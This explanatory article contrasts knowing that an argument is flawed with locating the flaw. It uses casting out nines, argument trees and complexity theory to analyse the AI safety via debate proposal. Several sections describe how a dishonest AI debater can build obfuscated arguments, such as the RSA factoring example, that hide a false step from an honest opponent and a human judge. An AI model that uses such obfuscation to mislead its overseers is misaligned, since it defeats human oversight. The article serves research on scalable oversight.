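# Knowing That an Argument Is Flawed Versus Finding the Flaw

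## How can someone know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step fails?

A person can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step fails if they have evidence against its conclusion from outside the argument. For example, a mathematician with a counterexample to a theorem knows that its published proof contains a mistake, even if they can't find it. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in this gap because one proposal for supervising AI has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who understands the question less well than they do. If the system defending the true answer can detect that its opponent's argument contains a mistake but can't locate it, the judge may have little basis for deciding between them.

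Casting out nines, an old way of checking long multiplication, is a small example. The checker adds up the digits of a number, and keeps adding until a single digit remains, with 9 counted as 0. That digit is the number's remainder on division by 9, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so multiplying the single digits for the two factors and reducing the result in the same way must give the digit for the answer. If it doesn't, the multiplication is wrong.

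Suppose someone multiplies 347 by 286 and gets 99,342. The digits of 347 add up to 14, which reduces to 5, and those of 286 add up to 16, which reduces to 7. Five times seven is 35, which reduces to 8, so the digits of the correct answer must also reduce to 8. The digits of 99,342 add up to 27, which reduces to 9, so the answer is wrong. The working contains nine single-digit multiplications with their carries and then five columns of addition, and a slip in any of them could have caused the mismatch.

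Someone who adds the digits incorrectly when checking a product can get a mismatch even if the product is correct, so the outside evidence has to be sound too. A match proves very little. MathWorld's *Casting Out Nines* reproduces a page from 1824 on which Abraham Lincoln multiplied 3,456,782 by 30,406 and wrote an extra zero in the answer, making it nearly ten times too large. An extra zero doesn't change the digit sum, so the wrong answer passed his check.

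### Argument trees and flaws

Longer arguments can have the same structure as the multiplication on paper. An argument tree starts from a claim and splits it into subclaims that together are said to imply it. Each subclaim splits again until the pieces, called leaves, are small enough for a judge to check directly. In the multiplication, the top claim is that 347 × 286 = 99,342. It has four subclaims, one for each row of the working (347 × 6 = 2,082, 347 × 80 = 27,860 and 347 × 200 = 69,400) and one for the sum of the rows. The claim that 347 × 80 = 27,860 splits into the digit operations 7 × 8 = 56, 4 × 8 + 5 = 38 and 3 × 8 + 3 = 27. Anyone who knows the times tables can check these and see that the second is wrong, because 4 × 8 + 5 is 37.

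A flaw is a step that the judge would reject on seeing it. It can be a false leaf, such as 4 × 8 + 5 = 38, or a claim that doesn't follow from its subclaims, even when every subclaim is true. Suppose a more careful person multiplies 347 by 286 and gets all the digits right, but forgets to shift the rows to the left, and so adds 2,082, 2,776 and 694 to get 5,552. Each row is a correct product of 347 and a single digit, and the addition is correct, but "347 × 286 = 5,552" doesn't follow from them. (Casting out nines doesn't detect this error either, because shifting a row doesn't change its remainder when divided by 9.) In the argument trees for physics questions in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, a flaw is likewise either an answer that its sub-answers don't imply or an answer that is plainly worse than the honest alternative.

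If the claim at the top of a finite argument tree is false, the tree must contain a flaw. The proof goes down the tree one level at a time:

1. Take the false claim at the top. If it is itself a leaf, it is a false leaf, which is a flaw.
2. If it has subclaims, ask whether it follows from them. If it doesn't, that step is a flaw.
3. If it does follow, the subclaims can't all be true, because then the claim would be true as well. At least one subclaim is false. Go to that one and start again from step 1.

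Each repetition goes one level deeper and the tree has a last level, so the process must end at a flaw.

An argument with a false conclusion must contain at least one flaw, and it may contain only one. If the argument is a tree in which each claim splits into *q* subclaims for *d* levels, it has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. With two-way splits and thirty levels, that is more than a billion leaves, and a single false one is enough to support a false conclusion.

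The proof shows that some subclaim is false, but not which one. Following step 3 requires knowing which subclaim that is, so the proof is not a method for finding the flaw, even though it looks like a set of directions.

The proof also depends on the word "imply". Many good arguments only make their conclusions likely, and a likely conclusion can be false even if every step is good. For these arguments, the guarantee covers only claims about the probabilities. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps to hold, each 99% likely, the chance that all hundred hold is about 37%, so an argument that presents the conclusion as nearly certain has a flaw. If the argument presents it as 37% likely and it turns out false, that doesn't show that any step was bad.

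### Existence and location

Flaw existence and flaw localization are easy to confuse. Flaw existence is the fact, or someone's knowledge, that at least one step of an argument fails. Flaw localization means naming a particular step that fails, so that the judge can look at it. The position of a bad step is a witness, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. Evidence that the conclusion is false implies, by the proof above, that a witness exists, but it doesn't show which step fails.

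A witness also does not imply that the conclusion is false. Someone who spots 4 × 8 + 5 = 38 in a calculation knows that it contains an error, but a second error further down might have cancelled the first and produced the right answer. Similarly, mathematicians sometimes find a gap in the proof of a theorem and later prove the theorem another way. A witness shows that the argument is flawed, but whether it also settles the question depends on what else is known.

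The two also differ in how easily one person can use them to convince another. A judge who has never heard of remainders can see that 4 × 8 + 5 = 38 is wrong. But before relying on a mismatch from casting out nines, the judge must accept that the method works, which requires a separate argument.

In the multiplication, the check that shows there is an error also makes it easy to locate, because it works on each row as well as on the whole. The first row passes, since 347 and 6 reduce to 5 and 6, whose product reduces to 3, and 2,082 also reduces to 3. The third row passes because both sides reduce to 1. The second row fails, since 5 times 8 is 40, which reduces to 4, while 27,860 reduces to 5. That leaves three steps to examine, one for each digit of 347. Going from knowing that something exists to finding it is harder when the outside evidence bears on the whole and on none of the parts,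 as when a quick test proves that a large number has factors without producing one.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check unaided. Two debaters each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper leaves to be tested by experiment in any particular setting.

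The judge never sees the whole argument tree, which may be astronomically large. The debaters follow a single path down it to one leaf that the judge can check. The paper's example is counting primes, which also works with small numbers. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are 26. They must then split the claim in half, and they say there are 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The honest debater replies that the second half is false, because there are only 10. The dishonest debater splits that half into 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and the honest debater again picks the false half. Four more rounds narrow the dispute to the claim that 96 is prime, so the judge only has to check that claim and some small sums.

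The honest debater won by choosing the false half six times in a row. If this debater had instead looked up the total in a table, they would know that it is 25 but have no counts for the shorter ranges. They would be certain that the count for one of the two halves is wrong, but not know which. After one wrong choice, the dishonest debater could give true answers from then on and win when the judge checks a true leaf. Guessing at every split succeeds one time in 64. With a hundred numbers, the honest debater could count the primes directly, but for the primes up to *n* binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps.

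Other rules of the game also make the location of a flaw matter. In competitive debating, leaving an opponent's point unanswered counts against a team, but Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, which allows a single path to stand in for the tree. In another of their examples, one debater attacks a proof thousands of pages long by naming a particular lemma as its *first* mistake, which concedes everything before it. If the other debater defends the lemma, the attacker can't simply move the complaint to an earlier line, and the dispute narrows to one inference that the judge can check, possibly without understanding half the words in it.

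On the AXRP podcast, Elizabeth Barnes, who ran experiments with human debaters, described the game as one debater holding a tree in their head while the other walks down it in search of a flawed leaf. A sound leaf at the end of the walk lets the judge trust the whole tree only if the opponent would have found a flawed leaf had there been one. If the opponent was guessing, the sound leaf is very weak evidence for the rest of the tree.

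### What the judge and the debaters can compute

How good a walker can be depends on how much computing it can do. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, usually counts a method as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. For an input of length 100, *n*<sup>2</sup> is ten thousand steps, while a method that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would keep a machine that runs a billion steps a second busy for some forty trillion years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the accepted standard of feasibility. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that the line is crude, since it counts a method taking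 *n*<sup>10,000</sup> steps as efficient but not one taking 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup>. He defends it mainly on the ground that it has separated fast methods from slow ones well in practice.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness that a polynomial-time procedure can check, even if the witness is hard to find. For example, a filled-in Sudoku grid is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, which would mean that finding a witness is sometimes harder than checking one.

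PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP. It also includes counting the primes up to a large number, because a machine can test the numbers one at a time and keep only a running total. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer after a polynomial-length debate between two perfect players. Without debaters, such a judge could solve only problems solvable in polynomial time.

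*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step, however hard. A machine follows a plan and occasionally asks the human a question, and these questions are the leaves of the tree. In this model, any checkable argument has a natural tree, made by repeatedly splitting the record of the checking procedure in half until each piece is a single step. A check that takes a million steps needs about twenty levels.

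The PSPACE result has limited relevance here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explains that the original definition of debate restricts only the judge, to polynomial time. An unlimited debater who knows that a flaw exists can find it by checking every leaf of the tree. Nobody expected real debaters to be unlimited. Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped AI debaters would have compact internal ways of representing a problem, good enough to guide them through trees far too large to search, but came to think this too optimistic. At each fork in the tree, a debater with limited computing power has to say which subclaim is false, and knowing that the claim above is false may not help it work that out.

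## How does the factoring example hide its error from both sides?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Suppose two debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest answer is yes. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, and therefore has none.

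The honest debater can quickly prove that the number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But if a debater could always identify the false claim, it could also find the factors, and no one knows how to do that for a number of this size. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either. It can run the same proof and learn that its conclusion is false, but it wrote the argument just by choosing *X*, which gives it no information about where the factors are.

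### Proving that a factor exists

The simplest proof that a number is composite uses a theorem of Fermat's. If *p* is a prime and *a* is a whole number that *p* doesn't divide, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *p*. To see why, multiply each of the numbers 1, 2, ..., *p* − 1 by *a* and take remainders. No two remainders are equal, so they are the original numbers in a different order. With *p* = 7 and *a* = 2, for example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. The product of the multiples therefore differs from the product of the original numbers by a multiple of *p*. But it is also *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> times the original product, so *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> must leave a remainder of 1.

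It follows that if 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> leaves any other remainder on division by an odd number *N*, then *N* isn't prime. Take *N* = 8,051. The number 2<sup>8,050</sup> has 2,424 digits, but nobody has to write it out. Squaring a power of 2 doubles its exponent, and one more multiplication by 2 adds 1 to it, so twelve squarings lead from 2<sup>1</sup> to 2<sup>8,050</sup>. Only the remainder on division by 8,051 has to be kept at each stage. For example, 2<sup>15</sup> leaves 564, and 564 × 564 × 2 = 636,192, which leaves 163, so 2<sup>31</sup> leaves 163. The whole calculation is:

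| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 8,051 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>1</sup> | 2 |
| 2<sup>3</sup> | 8 |
| 2<sup>7</sup> | 128 |
| 2<sup>15</sup> | 564 |
| 2<sup>31</sup> | 163 |
| 2<sup>62</sup> | 2,416 |
| 2<sup>125</sup> | 162 |
| 2<sup>251</sup> | 4,182 |
| 2<sup>503</sup> | 4,704 |
| 2<sup>1,006</sup> | 3,468 |
| 2<sup>2,012</sup> | 6,881 |
| 2<sup>4,025</sup> | 460 |
| 2<sup>8,050</sup> | 2,274 |

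The last remainder is 2,274, not 1, so 8,051 is composite. It equals 83 × 97, but neither factor appears in the calculation. The proof shows that 8,051 lacks a property that every prime has, without dividing 8,051 by any candidate factor. For RSA-2048, the same method takes about two thousand squarings, which a laptop does in well under a second.

Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but 2<sup>560</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561, as does the 560th power of every other number that shares no factor with 561. The Miller–Rabin test, which programmers use in practice, fixes this by also checking the remainders of smaller powers. If a prime *p* divides *x*<sup>2</sup> − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), it must divide one of the two brackets. So for a prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *p* − 1. On division by 561, 2<sup>140</sup>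 leaves 67, and the square of 67 leaves 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

When the Miller–Rabin test finds a number composite, it is always right. It can mistake a composite number for a prime, but for any composite number, at most a quarter of the possible starting values (the examples above use 2) lead to this mistake. The probability that twenty randomly chosen starting values all lead to it is less than one in a trillion.

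These tests occasionally reveal a factor. In the last example, 561 divides 66 × 68 but neither 66 nor 68, so it shares a factor with each, and the factor it shares with 66 is 33. This happens when a starting value passes Fermat's test but fails Miller–Rabin's. For 8,051, there are exactly two such values, 1,163 and 6,888. Subtracting 1 from the first gives 1,162 = 14 × 83, and 83 is a factor of 8,051. For a product of two large random primes, such values are so rare that nobody expects to come across one. If they were common, running the test a few times would be a fast way to factor.

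### Eight intervals, one of them false

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If 8,051 were a product of two smaller numbers, they couldn't both be greater than its square root, which is about 89.7. So it's enough to argue that no number from 2 to 89 divides it. The debater splits these 88 numbers into eight intervals of eleven (2–12, 13–23, and so on up to 79–89) and makes a separate claim that each interval contains no factor. Each of these claims splits into eleven leaves, such as "29 doesn't divide 8,051", each of which a judge can check with one division.

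The example is an argument tree with 88 leaves. The eight claims would imply that 8,051 is prime. The only false leaf is "83 doesn't divide 8,051", in the last interval.

The honest debater has calculated the remainder 2,274 and so knows that one of the eight claims is false, but the remainder doesn't show which one. If the honest debater guesses the interval 24–34, the dishonest debater can defend all eleven leaves, because they are all true. If the honest debater then picks 29, the judge finds that 8,051 = 29 × 277 + 18 and has no reason to doubt the argument. Guessing at both levels finds the false leaf one time in 88. Because the claims are joined by "and", a single false one makes the conclusion false. By the measure used in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), no other way of combining eight claims hides an error better.

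Nobody would lose this debate, because doing all 88 divisions takes a few minutes. The argument becomes useful to a dishonest debater only when there are too many candidates to try. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) describes the general case, in which *N* is a product of two large secret primes and the dishonest debater cuts the range up to *N* into intervals. At most two of the claims are wrong, one for each prime. The debater asserts every claim as if it knew the answer, but neither side can tell whether the claim about any given interval is true, so the opponent's only option is to check them all.

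Checking all the intervals would be feasible if there were only a few and each was small. To prevent this, the dishonest debater in the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes only *q* claims at a time. When the opponent objects to one interval, the debater cuts it into *q* smaller ones and claims that none of those contains a factor either. The square root of RSA-2048 is a little under 2<sup>1,024</sup>, so with eight intervals at a time it takes at most 342 levels to reach single numbers. The dishonest debater makes fewer than three thousand short claims over the whole debate, although the full tree of intervals has around 10<sup>308</sup> leaves.

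### Where to make the cuts

As stated, the two-claim version gives the honest debater a safe objection whatever *X* is. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above it, so the claim that there is no prime factor above *X* is certainly false if *X* is less than the square root, and the claim that there is none below *X* is certainly false if *X* is greater. The dishonest debater can avoid this by arguing only about numbers up to the square root, as in the example with 8,051, since those are the only numbers it needs to cover.

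Cutting that range into equal halves would also fail. The primes in RSA-2048 have about 1,024 binary digits each. If the honest debater knows that both have exactly 1,024, they also know that the smaller one is at least 2<sup>1,023</sup>, which puts it in the upper half. Barnes and Christiano say in a footnote that *X* should be a number for which the debaters think either side is about equally likely to contain no factors. Each cut should therefore divide the *plausible* places for the factor evenly, given everything the debaters know. A debater who has only the result of a compositeness test and general knowledge about how people choose such primes can then only guess.

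### Why naming the false interval amounts to factoring

The honest debater can't do better than guess which interval is wrong, because any debater who could reliably identify it from *N* without knowing the factor could also factor *N*.

Suppose someone has a method that takes a composite number *N* and a range cut into two parts, at least one of which contains a factor, and always names a part that does. The method could be a formula, a trained AI system or a lucky instinct. They can then factor *N* as follows:

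1. Start with the range from 2 to the square root of *N*. Since *N* is composite, this range contains a factor.
2. Cut the range in half and use the method to name a half that contains a factor.
3. Keep that half and discard the other. If more than one number is left, go back to step 2.

Every range kept contains a factor, so the last number left is a factor. For 8,051, the search takes seven rounds, which leave 46–89, 68–89, 79–89, 79–84, 82–84, 82–83 and finally 83.

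If *N* has *n* binary digits, searching the whole range up to *N* takes about *n* rounds, and searching only up to its square root takes about half as many. For RSA-2048, the shorter search uses the method at most 1,024 times. If each use took polynomial time, the whole procedure would too, because it uses the method at most *n* times. Therefore, if factoring takes more than polynomial time, naming the false interval does too. The same argument applies to a debater that chooses among *q* intervals, which takes fewer rounds.

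The method has to work for every cut, or at least for every cut the search reaches. Knowing the right side for one particular *X* gives at most one bit of information about the factor, which is far from enough to identify it.

The method doesn't have to be right every time, however. Suppose a debater guesses its way down the tree and reaches the false leaf in one debate out of a hundred, with its choices varying from one debate to the next. Someone could run a few hundred debates, divide *N* by the number at the end of each one, and almost certainly find a correct factor. So a debater that usually fails but wins often enough to matter in training would also be a factoring method.

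The reverse is easy, since anyone who knows the factors of *N* can see which intervals contain them. Finding the flaw in this argument therefore takes about as much work as factoring *N*, but one run of a compositeness test is enough to show that the flaw exists.

### How sure is anyone that factoring is hard?

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the assumption is well tested because RSA encryption, which protects banking and websites, depends on it. Testing whether a number is composite, by contrast, has had a proven polynomial-time method since 2002. The assumption applies only to ordinary computers, since a large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time with a known algorithm.

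The best practical method for factoring large numbers is the general number field sieve. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used it in September 2026 to factor RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits, and the computation took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reported that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then factored a number with 896 binary digits in ten days, using up to 2,048 processors at a time. AI systems helped with the programming in both cases, but neither result came from a new factoring algorithm. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work as the number Weis factored.

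Rumours spread at the end of November 2026 that an AI company had broken RSA with 2048-bit keys. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that no company had claimed this and that the rumours appeared to be wrong. That month, Google published a paper in which its AI system Cogentic claims the first improvement since 1992 in the proven time limit for factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) noted that the proof still needed checking and offered no practical way to break RSA. Results like this one put an upper limit on how long factoring takes, but nobody has a lower limit that would rule out a fast method.

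If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring, the example would fail in theory but might still work in practice for some time. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* calculates that a method needing *n*<sup>10</sup> steps would take about 41 million years on RSA-2048, even at a billion billion steps a second. In an actual debate, the example depends on whether the debaters can factor its particular number with the computing power they have.

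### Why Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat a debate

Barnes and Christiano offer the example only as a simplistic illustration and say they don't believe it would cause a problem for debate. In their version, the honest debater also argues in two steps, first that some lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the compositeness test is always right when it finds a number composite. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these steps must be wrong, though it can't say which. Both debaters are then making the same complaint about each other. If the judge checks steps at random, the honest argument passes every time and the dishonest one passes almost every time.

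But the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could point out that the proof behind a compositeness test is far easier to check than a search for factors, so if nobody finds a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor in a huge range means very little. A reader commenting on the post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step on the honest side. That seems feasible here, since the proof of Fermat's theorem fits in a paragraph, and a judge who has checked the proof and the arithmetic can ignore the intervals. A judge might also learn to distrust any argument that consists of a long list of unsearched intervals. And because anyone can multiply two primes, the honest debater could challenge the dishonest one with numbers whose factors it already knows.

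Factoring may also hide errors unusually well. One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post suggests that a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with primes but may often be hard elsewhere, perhaps recognizably so. Someone points out in reply that in most tasks of the form "find the best *X*", further work gradually turns up better answers, so an opponent who can spend more effort can show that the first answer was poor. A search for factors gives no such partial progress, so someone who has ruled out half of the candidates for a factor of RSA-2048 still has nothing to show the judge.

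## What kind of computational problem is finding the flaw?

In the factoring example, finding the flaw takes about as much work as factoring. Many false arguments are far easier to search. For example, a person can find the slip in a written calculation of 347 × 286 by hand in a few minutes. The difference comes mostly from how long the argument is compared with its description, and from whether the searcher can tell which of its intermediate claims are true.

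Computer scientists state the task as a search problem with an exact input and output. The input is an argument and quickly checkable evidence that its conclusion is false. The output is a step in the argument that fails its check.

### Evidence as part of the input

Logical formulas are an example. Suppose a formula has two variables, *x* and *y*, that can each be true or false, and two conditions, "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*". Setting both variables to true meets both conditions, so the formula is satisfiable. A refutation is a proof that no choice of values meets all of a formula's conditions, so any refutation of this one must contain a flaw.

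Resolution is a simple system for writing refutations. Every line is a clause, meaning a list of options joined by "or". There are two rules. The resolution rule takes "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*" and derives "*A* or *B*", which is sound because *x* and "not *x*" can't both be true. The weakening rule adds options to an earlier line. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which has no options and which no choice of values can satisfy. Here is a false refutation of the formula above:

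| Line | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* | condition of the formula |
| 2 | not *x* or *y* | condition of the formula |
| 3 | *y* | resolution of lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | not *y* | weakening of line 2 |
| 5 | empty clause | resolution of lines 3 and 4 |

The flaw is line 4, because weakening only adds options and can't turn "not *x* or *y*" into "not *y*".

Li, Li and Ren (2024), in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, give the exact search problem for arguments of this kind. The input is a formula, a choice of values that supposedly satisfies it, and a supposed refutation. An answer is either a line that doesn't follow from the lines it cites or a condition that the values fail to meet. The problem is total, meaning that every input has an answer. If the values met every condition and every line followed from the lines it cites, every line would be true for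 those values, including the empty clause, which is always false.

The problem is total only because the values are part of the input. If the input were just a formula and a supposed refutation, the formula could be unsatisfiable and the refutation correct, and there would be no flaw to find. One could add a promise that the formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a fast way to check whether that promise holds. But it is easy to check whether given values satisfy a formula, and if they don't, any condition they fail is an answer.

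The honest debater in the factoring example has checkable evidence, because anyone can rerun a compositeness test. A debater that knows the conclusion is false only because a reliable source said so has a promise that it is false, which others can't check this way.

A proof's length alone can show that it is flawed, even when its conclusion is true and so has no counterexample. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many lines to prove the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Any resolution proof of the principle that is shorter than Haken's bound allows must contain an invalid line. Most of the work by Li and colleagues is about how hard it is to find that line.

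### Why the search is probably not NP-hard

TFNP is the class of total search problems whose answers have length at most polynomial in the input's length and can be checked in polynomial time. Finding a flaw is in TFNP if the evidence is part of the input and each step can be checked in polynomial time.

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to show that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Early work on TFNP by Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that this almost certainly can't be done for total problems. Suppose that finding flaws were NP-hard. Then there would be a fast procedure that translates any formula *F* into an argument with evidence against its conclusion, and another that turns any flaw in that argument into either values that satisfy *F* or a correct verdict that there are none. This would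 have a surprising consequence:

1. Take a formula *F* that no values satisfy, and translate it into an argument.
2. Because the problem is total, the argument has a flaw.
3. Write down the position of the flaw. Anyone can repeat the translation, check that the step fails, and run the second procedure, which gives the verdict that no values satisfy *F*.
4. The position of the flaw is therefore a short, quickly checkable proof that *F* is unsatisfiable.

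Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. That is equivalent to NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a quickly checkable witness. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP differ. For example, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a Sudoku has no solution as the grids get larger.

TFNP still includes problems that are thought to be hard, such as factoring. Pavel Hubáček and colleagues have also shown that if some problems in NP are hard on average, and not just for a few unusual inputs, then so are some problems in TFNP. But nobody can currently prove that any problem in TFNP is hard, because such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence consists of reductions, which show that a fast method for finding flaws would also quickly solve some other problem that people have failed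 to solve quickly.

### Arguments written out and arguments given by a rule

Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* that finding the flaw in an explicit proof, meaning one written out in full, takes only polynomial time in any proof system, because one can check every line. This is true however well the author has disguised the error. The work grows with the length of the proof, all of which is part of the input.

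A succinct argument is a short procedure that produces any requested step of a much longer text. The procedure is usually a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of simple logical operations. For a resolution refutation, the circuit takes a line number and returns the clause on that line, the rule used to derive it and the numbers of the lines it cites. If the line numbers have 100 binary digits, a circuit with a few thousand operations can describe an argument with about 10<sup>30</sup> lines. A computer can still check any one line quickly, but there are too many lines to check them all.

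Debates usually involve succinct arguments. The argument that RSA-2048 has no small factors has far too many leaves to write out, but the sentence "leaf *d* is the claim that *d* doesn't divide RSA-2048" describes them all. More generally, a debater is a machine of limited size that can answer questions about a tree nobody has written out, so it plays the same role as the circuit.

The difference between checkable evidence and a promise becomes very large when the argument is succinct. *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) shows how to turn any formula *F* with *n* variables into a succinct argument that *F* is unsatisfiable. The argument goes through all 2<sup>*n*</sup> choices of values in order. At each one, it claims that this choice doesn't satisfy *F* and concludes that no choice so far does. A step is false exactly when its choice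 satisfies *F*, so the argument is flawed exactly when *F* is satisfiable, and anyone who finds a flaw also finds values that satisfy *F*.

A fast method for finding the flaw in any such argument, given only a promise that there is one, could also decide whether any formula is satisfiable. We could run it on the argument for *F*, stop it at its time limit, and test whatever it produces. If the result doesn't lead to values that satisfy *F*, there are none. So the promise version is NP-hard. But if the input includes values that satisfy *F*, the search is trivial, because their place in the list is the position of a flaw. The compositeness test lies between these cases, since anyone can check it but its result doesn't include a flaw's position.

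### Wrong Proof

Goldberg and Papadimitriou also define a general problem, Wrong Proof, of finding errors in succinct proofs. It starts from a logical system in which a single line can be checked quickly and which is consistent, meaning that correct use of its rules never leads to a contradiction. The input is a circuit that describes a proof with 2<sup>*n*</sup> lines, two of which contradict each other, at known positions. The task is to find a line that doesn't follow in the way the circuit's output indicates. The contradiction guarantees that such a line exists, so no separate evidence of an error is necessary.

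Their system, Q-EFF, has the ordinary rules of logic, allows lines with "for every" and "there exists", and lets a line define a new function in terms of earlier ones. Since the proof has exponentially many lines, it can define an exponentially long sequence of functions, each built from the one before.

PTFNP, for "provable TFNP", is the class of all search problems that reduce to Wrong Proof in this system. Researchers doubt that TFNP as a whole has a hardest problem to which all the others reduce. PTFNP has one by definition, and it contains the five standard subclasses of TFNP, each of which corresponds to a simple fact that guarantees an answer:

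| Class | Why there is always an answer |
|---|---|
| PPP | If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons share a hole. |
| PPAD | If a network of arrows has a node with unequal numbers of arrows in and out, it has another such node. |
| PPADS | The same fact as for PPAD, but the answer must be a node unbalanced in the opposite direction. |
| PPA | If a network has a node with an odd number of links, it has another such node. |
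| PLS | A network of arrows without loops has a dead end. |

All five facts can fail for infinite structures. For example, an endless path of arrows has no dead end. The proof that a false conclusion implies a flaw can also fail for infinite argument trees, because it relies on the tree having a last level.

PPP is an example of how these problems turn into flaws. Suppose a circuit computes a function with 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs and only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible outputs. Two inputs must have the same output, but finding such a pair, called a collision, can be very hard. (Cryptographers design hash functions to make this infeasible.) Goldberg and Papadimitriou build a long proof in two parts. One part correctly proves that a collision exists. The other goes through all pairs of inputs, claims that each pair has different outputs, and concludes that there is no collision. The two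 parts contradict each other, and the only errors are at pairs that do collide, so finding an error means finding a collision.

The correct part works by shrinking the function. For example, suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have outputs 3, 1, 2 and 1:

1. Remove input 4 and output 3. Input 1 had output 3, so give it the output that input 4 had, which is 1. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 now have outputs 1, 1 and 2.
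2. Remove input 3 and output 2. Neither remaining input has output 2, so nothing else changes. Inputs 1 and 2 both have output 1, which is a collision.
3. Go back up. Inputs 1 and 2 also collide in the function with three inputs. But input 1 got its output there from input 4, so the collision in the original function is between 2 and 4.

With 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs, the proof uses about 2<sup>*n*</sup> functions. Each step is easy to check, but following them all down and back up would take exponential time. So a valid proof that a collision exists doesn't have to give a feasible way to find one.

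Goldberg and Papadimitriou say that their results were already implicit in work by logicians, some of which uses weaker systems than Q-EFF. They also note that earlier formal proofs about prime numbers imply that factoring is in PTFNP. If that is right, a fast general method for Wrong Proof would break RSA.

### When a proof that the flaw exists also finds it

Some proofs that an answer exists do lead to a fast way of finding one. Logicians study this with bounded arithmetic, a family of weak theories about whole numbers. One of them, S<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup>, roughly captures reasoning that uses only polynomial-time concepts. Sam Buss proved in the 1980s that if S<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup> can prove that a search problem in TFNP always has an answer, then some polynomial-time method finds one. Buss and Jan Krajíček later showed that for a somewhat stronger theory, T<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup>,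 the search problem is no harder than those in PLS.

If a search is hard, then, the proof that it always succeeds must use stronger reasoning than S<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup> allows. Fleming and colleagues note, for example, that if S<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup> could prove the 2002 polynomial-time primality test correct, there would be a polynomial-time method for factoring. The test's correctness includes the claim that every number it labels composite has a factor, and Buss's theorem would turn a proof of that claim into a way of finding the factor. So if factoring is hard, the honest debater's certainty that the flaw exists depends on mathematics that can't be carried out in S<sub>2</sub><sup>1</sup>.

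### A hard search inside a trivial formula

PLS stands for polynomial local search. A typical problem in the class is to find a solution that no small change improves. Each improvement is easy to find, but reaching such a solution this way may take exponentially many of them. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method solves every problem in PLS.

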